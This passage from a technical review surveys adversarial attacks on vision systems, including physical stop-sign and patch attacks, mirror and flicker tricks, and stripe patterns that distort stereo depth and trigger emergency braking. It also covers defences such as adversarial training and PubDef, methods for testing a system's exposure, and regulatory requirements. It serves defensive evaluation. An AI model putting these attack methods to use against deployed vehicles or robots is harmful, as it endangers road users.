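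These tests cover only the least promising choice of negative class. The experiments with AIM and NatADiff used published classifiers, and NEU gives no success rates for Negative Class Guidance. Researchers could measure the effect on a deployed service by running the random-class comparison suggested earlier.

### What a camera does to a perturbation

An attacker who uploads a file controls every pixel value, but to fool a car's camera, the attacker has to put the pattern on a real object, and the scene and the camera then change how it appears in the image.

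- A printer cannot reproduce every colour and blurs the finest detail, so it changes the pattern before any camera sees it.
- Distance averages the pattern away. Suppose a picture is 224 pixels wide and carries random changes of 16 up or down. If it fills only 56 pixels of the camera's view, each camera pixel averages 16 of the original ones, and the typical change falls to about 4.
- A sign seen from an angle of 60 degrees appears half as wide, which squeezes the pattern in one direction.
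- In half the light, a difference of 16 between neighbouring points shrinks to about 8, while the camera's own noise does not shrink in proportion. Coloured light also changes the balance between red, green and blue.

Attackers respond by optimising the pattern over many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions, much as the diverse-inputs method averages over resized copies of an image. They also often use a visible but harmless-looking patch instead of faint noise, so many physical attacks have no perturbation budget in the usual sense.

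*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) reviews attacks that overcame some of these obstacles. In one, a published object detector consistently misidentified an altered stop sign under physical conditions. In another, a printed patch on a car's bonnet hid the car from the detector YOLOv3, indoors and outdoors. A pattern resembling a QR code hid pedestrians from infrared detectors over a range of viewing angles.

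Other attacks use light. Researchers reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign with a mirror, and a classifier read it as 80 km/h. Others used patches that reflect a car's headlights back towards it, so they are active at night and inconspicuous by day. An attack called GhostStripe exploits a camera's rolling shutter, which records an image row by row. Lights that flicker too fast for people to notice leave stripes in the image, which caused a system to misread traffic signs.

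Some of these patterns do transfer. Gupta and Passerone describe road posters that made several detectors report objects that were not there, and that also worked in physical tests. But many of the detectors attacked are published research models such as YOLOv3. A production vehicle may combine several cameras with radar or lidar and track an object over many frames, so fooling one detector may not change how the vehicle drives.

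### Stripes that mislead stereo cameras

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, tested commercial cameras directly, and did so without a surrogate or any other adversarial machine learning. A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. It finds the same point in both images and measures how far the point has shifted between them. The distance is

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

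where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ is the gap between the lenses and $d$ is the shift in pixels.

Regular stripes make this matching ambiguous because each stripe looks like its neighbours. For example, a hypothetical camera with a focal length of 700 pixels and lenses 12 centimetres apart would see an obstacle 10 metres away shifted by 8.4 pixels between its two images. If the stripes repeat every 4 pixels and the camera matches a neighbouring stripe instead, it measures a shift of 12.4 or 4.4 pixels and places the obstacle at 6.8 or 19.1 metres. The study traces the weakness to how cameras sample pixels and correct their images through calibration, which affects the match they choose.

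Bhupathiraju and colleagues made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer on a commercial ZED2 camera. They also tested an Intel RealSense D435, two standard matching algorithms and three neural networks, and found a similar weakness in the networks. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework. In simulation, the attack worked at speeds up to 40 km/h.

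In the driving test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle at a controlled facility, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, notes that the same error can occur without an attacker, for example from the regular stripes of a fence.

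*DepthVanish* (2025) notes that earlier attacks on stereo depth were mostly digital and needed full access to the model. The stripes work across systems because all stereo systems have to solve the same matching problem, which repeated patterns make ambiguous even for an algorithm that has learned nothing. Most other transferred examples rely on non-robust features that networks share, usually because they learned them from similar photographs. Since the stripes don't depend on learned features, an attacker who can use them has little reason to train a surrogate.

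### Demonstrations and crimes

The successful attacks described above are all demonstrations by researchers. They show that such attacks are possible under the test conditions, but not how often people use them to do harm.

The evidence on criminal use is indirect. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues write that adversarial examples have mostly remained "a theoretical curiosity", with limited practical consequence despite thousands of papers. One reason they give is that simpler methods, such as a physical sticker or an unusual input, often work just as well when the change doesn't need to be invisible. They expect adversarial examples to have more practical effect as more people rely on a model's description of a picture, because users get no warning from a change they can't see.

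Failures of deployed vision systems are better documented than attacks on them. Gupta and Passerone cite a fatal incident in Florida involving a Tesla on Autopilot, and a self-driving Uber vehicle that hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. They use both as evidence that vehicle vision is not robust enough, and attribute neither to an attacker. Attacks could also be hard to find in records of such failures, because the altered picture looks ordinary and an operator who sees only the wrong answer may take it for a routine mistake.

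## Defences and estimating a system's exposure

An operator can defend against attackers who need gradients or many replies by keeping the model's weights secret, returning only the top label, capping the number of requests and watching for suspicious patterns. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* that a query-based attack is easy to spot in the request history because it sends a long run of nearly identical images. A transfer attack does not create this pattern because it sends the operator's system only one ordinary-looking image.

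Keeping a classifier's weights secret gives little protection on its own. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, combined 24 public surrogates with 11 attack methods and measured each classifier's accuracy under the most damaging of the 264 combinations. The accuracy of undefended classifiers fell from 96.3% on CIFAR-10 and 80.4% on ImageNet to 0.0% on both, so an attacker using the best combination could not have done more damage with access to the weights.

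The restrictions still make it harder to train a surrogate on the victim model's outputs, as Papernot and colleagues did, and they help keep the weights secret, which some defences require. A model inside a phone or a car is less well protected, because an attacker who owns the device may be able to extract it.

### Adversarial training and borrowed examples

Adversarial training looks for the weights $\theta$ that give the lowest loss when an attacker makes the worst change the budget allows:

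$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J_\theta(x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Adversarial training attacks the current model at each training step to approximate the inner maximum, which is the highest loss that an allowed perturbation can cause. This training lowers accuracy on unaltered images, probably because the model has to give up non-robust features that help classify them.

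Early adversarial training on ImageNet used one-step attacks to save computation. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that this made models seem more robust than they were. An Inception-v3 network trained this way had an error rate of 26.6% on one-step examples made on the network itself, but 36.3% on examples made on a different network, Inception-v4. An attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one without it. Training had curved the loss near each image so that the gradient no longer pointed towards the model's weaknesses, which is called gradient masking. When the attacker took a small random step before computing the gradient, the error rate rose to 64.8%.

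Their remedy generates some of the adversarial training examples on other, fixed networks, so the model in training can't weaken those attacks by distorting its own gradient. With a perturbation budget of about 16/255, the most damaging attack from networks not used in training caused an error rate of 51.2% on an undefended Inception-v3, 40.8% after one-step adversarial training and 33.4% when three other networks also supplied examples. Error on unaltered images rose from 22.0% to 24.2%. On the larger Inception-ResNet-v2, error under attack fell from 44.4% to 27.0%, while accuracy on unaltered images dropped by only 0.6 points. Iterated white-box attacks still defeated these models.

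PubDef goes further and takes all its adversarial examples from public models. Sitawarin and colleagues motivate it with a game in which the attacker picks a surrogate and the defender picks a model. With four defended models, each trained against one surrogate, the defender's best strategy was to choose among them at random, which gave an expected accuracy of 73.0%. A single model trained against all four surrogates scored between 90.4% and 96.3%, depending on which one the attacker used.

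Training against every public model is impractical, so PubDef uses one model from each of four groups. One group is trained ordinarily, one is trained to resist noise and blur, and two are adversarially trained, each with a different kind of perturbation budget. The CIFAR-100 and ImageNet versions use three groups because few public models exist for the fourth. Using all 24 surrogates instead raised accuracy under attack by only about one point and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about one point.

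The table gives accuracy on unaltered images, then accuracy under the most damaging combination.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% / 0.0% | 81.5% / 0.0% | 80.4% / 0.0% |
| Best adversarially trained model | 85.3% / 68.8% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 63.0% / 36.2% |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9% / 66.7% | 63.9% / 39.1% | Not run |
| PubDef | 96.1% / 88.6% | 76.2% / 50.8% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

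PubDef protects better than adversarial training and reduces accuracy far less. It also remains fairly accurate against attacks it wasn't trained on. On ImageNet, its accuracy was 70.6% against the attacks used in training and 63.0% against the strongest of the others.

The protection depends on the attacker being unable to train or fine-tune a surrogate, which is a weak point because DRA, one of the strongest attacks in the 2026 benchmark, fine-tunes its surrogate. A white-box attack also cut PubDef's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0%, and a query-based attack with 1,000 queries cut it to 8.8%. Adding random noise to each input raised accuracy under the query-based attack to 79.8% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 96.1% to 88.9%. That loss cancels much of PubDef's advantage for operators who need the noise because they can't limit queries.

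### Ensembles with unlike gradients

An operator can also run several models and combine their answers, in the hope that an example that fools one will not fool the rest. TRS trains the members to have gradients that point in unrelated directions. For two members with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, *TRS* adds this penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda_a\,|\cos(g_1, g_2)| + \lambda_b \max_{\|\hat x - x\|_\infty \le r}\big(\|g_1(\hat x)\| + \|g_2(\hat x)\|\big)$$

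The first term is smallest when the gradients are perpendicular. Without the absolute value, training would push them towards opposite directions, and the two models' predictions would conflict. The second term penalises the gradients at the point near each image where they are largest, which makes the models smoother.

The smoothness term matters, as the theory predicted, but testing with only one-step attacks would have favoured the ensemble trained without it. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 5/255, an ensemble trained with the cosine term alone kept 56.1% accuracy under a one-step white-box attack, compared with 44.2% for full TRS. Under a 50-step attack, accuracy was 0.0% for the cosine term alone and 15.1% for TRS.

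Perpendicular gradients offer limited protection against a surrogate outside the ensemble. If three members have perpendicular gradients, an outside gradient can have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58, with each of them. In the earlier linear example, a cosine of 0.2 was enough to fool the victim. Against attacks from public surrogates, TRS with adversarial training did better than a single adversarially trained model on CIFAR-100 and slightly worse on CIFAR-10. Sitawarin and colleagues lacked the resources to train it on ImageNet.

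### Cleaning the input

Other defences change the image before it reaches the classifier and leave the classifier itself unchanged. The simplest reduce the number of colour levels, or randomly resize and pad the image. Attackers have adapted to random resizing and padding with the diverse inputs method, which averages gradients over the same transformation.

A trained denoiser tries to remove the perturbation. One won a 2017 competition between attacks and defences with an average accuracy of 95.3%, but Tramèr and colleagues note that some attacks reduced its accuracy to 11.8%. An attacker would look for such a weakness, which the average does not show. A rival entry, which randomly altered each image before passing it to Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble-trained network, kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every attack submitted.

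Diffusion purification adds random noise to the image, then uses a diffusion model to remove it. The protection has to come from the denoising, which redraws fine detail to resemble the model's training photographs, because the added noise alone has too little effect on the classifier's score to mask the perturbation. For example, in a linear score with 150,528 weights of equal size $m$, a perfectly aligned perturbation of 16/255 moves the score by about 9,400$m$, while random noise with a standard deviation of a quarter of the pixel range typically moves it by only 97$m$. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much erases the subject. A perturbation with broad, smooth shapes may survive because it looks like part of the picture.

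This could explain an early finding about DiffPure, the best-known method of this kind. Its developers reported high white-box robustness, but Zhao and colleagues found it vulnerable to transferred examples with robust perturbations. After testing nine defences, they concluded that the best attack against one may not be the best against another.

### Results against newer attacks

The 2026 benchmark from Wang and colleagues gives a more current picture. The table gives untargeted success rates at a budget of 16/255.

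| Defence | How it works | Plain iterated attack | OPS | DRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | Adversarial training | 39.7% | 60.9% | 70.8% |
| RS | Majority vote over noisy copies | 26.2% | 69.4% | 85.7% |
| HGD | Trained denoiser | 5.9% | 98.1% | 93.2% |
| NRP | Trained purifier | 42.3% | 92.5% | 86.4% |
| DiffPure | Diffusion purification | 8.7% | 88.9% | 75.3% |

The plain attack transfers poorly, so its column is a rough guide to how often each defence errs without an effective attack. By that measure, HGD and DiffPure reduce ordinary accuracy only a little on these images, but they fail against OPS. Adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy the most or nearly the most, but it loses the least accuracy to a strong attack. None of the five defences protects well at this budget. The benchmark does not include PubDef or TRS, so it doesn't show whether their earlier results would hold against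 OPS or DRA.

### Defences against negative-class guidance

Researchers have tested several defences against guided attacks, but seldom to measure the effect of the guidance. Tramèr and colleagues trained their networks on one-step examples aimed at the least likely class, and included such examples in their tests. Unguided fast gradient sign attacks transferred best in those tests, which agrees with the results on commercial services.

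PubDef was tested against Admix, which blends a faint picture from another class into the input image. On ImageNet, the most damaging attack combined Admix with momentum, shifting and resizing, so the result can't be credited to the negative class. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, Admix beat diverse inputs on all five defences, by 0.4 points on the adversarially trained network and 8.7 on HGD. Those gains may come from the two attacks using different numbers of image copies, as they seem to on undefended models. VA-I-FGSM adds gradients for other classes to the plain iterated attack and uses a larger step. It gained 11.5 points on NRP but less than two on each of the other four defences.

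AIM's targeted examples, guided by a picture of the target class, were classified as that class 30.3% of the time on HGD and less than 1% on the other four defences. A defence that fails to prevent errors can therefore still stop an attacker from choosing which error occurs. However, the targeted version of OPS succeeded about half the time on the same defences, so this protection is unreliable. The benchmark has no results for NEU's Negative Class Guidance.

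### Choosing surrogates for a test

An operator who wants to know how exposed a system is can make adversarial examples on several surrogates and count how many fool the system. It is hard to choose surrogates that represent those an attacker might use. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that testing every possible surrogate and attack is infeasible, and propose choosing a few surrogates based on their similarity to the operator's model.

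They measure similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA). The operator runs the same images through both networks and, for a layer in each, records how alike every pair of images is in that layer's output. This gives two tables, $K$ and $L$. After centring them, CKA is the cosine between them:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K, L) = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

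A score of 1 means that the similarities between images are the same in both layers, up to an overall scale. Averaging this score over pairs of layers gives a score for the two networks.

The procedure then works as follows:

1. Pick an upper and a lower threshold. Cox and Bunzel suggest about 0.55 and 0.35, because most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57 against each other.
2. Choose at least one surrogate above the upper threshold and at least one below the lower. The total should be more than two, and preferably five or more.
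3. Make adversarial examples on each surrogate and test them on the model before release.
4. Use a regression to estimate the risk from transferred attacks.

Similar surrogates should reveal the weaknesses most likely to transfer, and dissimilar ones should reveal weaknesses the similar ones miss. This relies on similar representations meaning shared weaknesses, an assumption that Cox and Bunzel do not test. Their paper reports no experiments and does not specify the regression. Part of its argument that full coverage is infeasible also relies on work on poisoned training data, a different problem.

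*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) tested 14 attacks on 20 networks and trained a decision tree to predict transfer between each pair from their similarity and the number of layers in each network. For targeted attacks that don't use gradients, 96.1% of the predictions were within one percentage point of the actual value. For projected gradient descent and the fast gradient sign method, fewer than 4% were, and the tree did worse overall than always guessing the average. An operator would most need an estimate for these two methods, because their transfer varied most.

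Even the accurate predictions may have little to do with similarity. Klause and Bunzel split the data by pair, so the same networks could appear in both training and testing, and the number of layers largely identifies each network. The tree may have learned which networks are easy to fool. SqueezeNet, for example, was most similar to MNASNet, but transfer between them was among the lowest. Klause and Bunzel also report that transferred projected gradient descent succeeded 75% of the time when targeted and 46% when untargeted, the reverse of the usual finding.

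Training method may be a better basis for choosing surrogates. Sitawarin and colleagues found that it mattered more to their defence than architecture did, and leaving out the surrogate trained to resist noise and blur lowered accuracy under attack by 31.7 points. An operator could take one surrogate from each of the study's groups, then add one trained to imitate the operator's own model, since a determined attacker might train one too.

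### Three risks from one test

Suppose an operator tests 100 images that the model classifies correctly. Adversarial examples made on surrogate A fool the model on 30 of them, those made on B on 20, and those made on C on 10. Five images are vulnerable to both A and B, and there is no other overlap. The average success rate is 20% and the best single surrogate reaches 30%, but the union, meaning the images vulnerable to at least one surrogate, is 55%.

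Each figure measures the risk from a different kind of attacker. The average applies to someone who picks one of the three surrogates at random. The best single rate applies to someone who knows which surrogate works best, perhaps after a few trial queries. The union applies to someone who can submit all three versions of an image and needs only one to work. PubDef's published figures are best single rates, so an attacker with several attempts per image could succeed more often than they indicate.

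How a fourth surrogate changes the figures depends on which one is added. Attacks made with D fool the model on no images, while attacks made with E fool it on 60, including 25 where attacks made with A, B and C all failed.

| Surrogates tested | Average | Best single | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 20% | 30% | 55% |
| A, B, C and D | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| A, B, C and E | 30% | 60% | 80% |

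Adding the useless surrogate D lowers the average without making the system any safer, so an operator who reports only an average can improve it by adding poor surrogates. The union never falls as surrogates are added, but it covers only the surrogates tested. The results did not show that 25 more images were vulnerable until the operator tried E.

The precision of the estimate also depends on the number of images tested. If an attack fools the system on none of 100 randomly chosen images, its true success rate could still be about 3%.

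### When low transfer means weak surrogates

Adversarially trained models make stronger surrogates, especially against each other. In *Defense That Attacks*, the victims' accuracy under attack averaged 9.0% when surrogate and victim were both adversarially trained convolutional networks. An operator who tests an adversarially trained model with only ordinary surrogates can therefore greatly underestimate its exposure.

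Two checks help to interpret a low transfer rate. The operator can try the same examples on an undefended model that is known to be vulnerable. If they fail there as well, the low rate is weak evidence that the defence works. The operator can also run a white-box attack on the system itself. The low transfer rate is more credible if this attack rarely succeeds. If it nearly always succeeds, as it does on PubDef, the system still has weaknesses, and its safety depends on attackers not having a surrogate that shares them.

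### What official texts ask

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its current taxonomy of adversarial machine learning in March 2025. The taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and describes defences and their limits. It covers transfer as one way to attack a model without seeing its weights. It is voluntary guidance and sets no maximum attack success rate for a system.

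Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding, but applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their protections must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, which the article describes as inputs designed to make a model make a mistake. The article doesn't specify a perturbation budget, a set of surrogates or whether to use average or worst-case risk, so an operator has to justify those choices.

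The Act's 2024 text applies Article 15 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and no later than 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Operators should therefore check which dates are in force.
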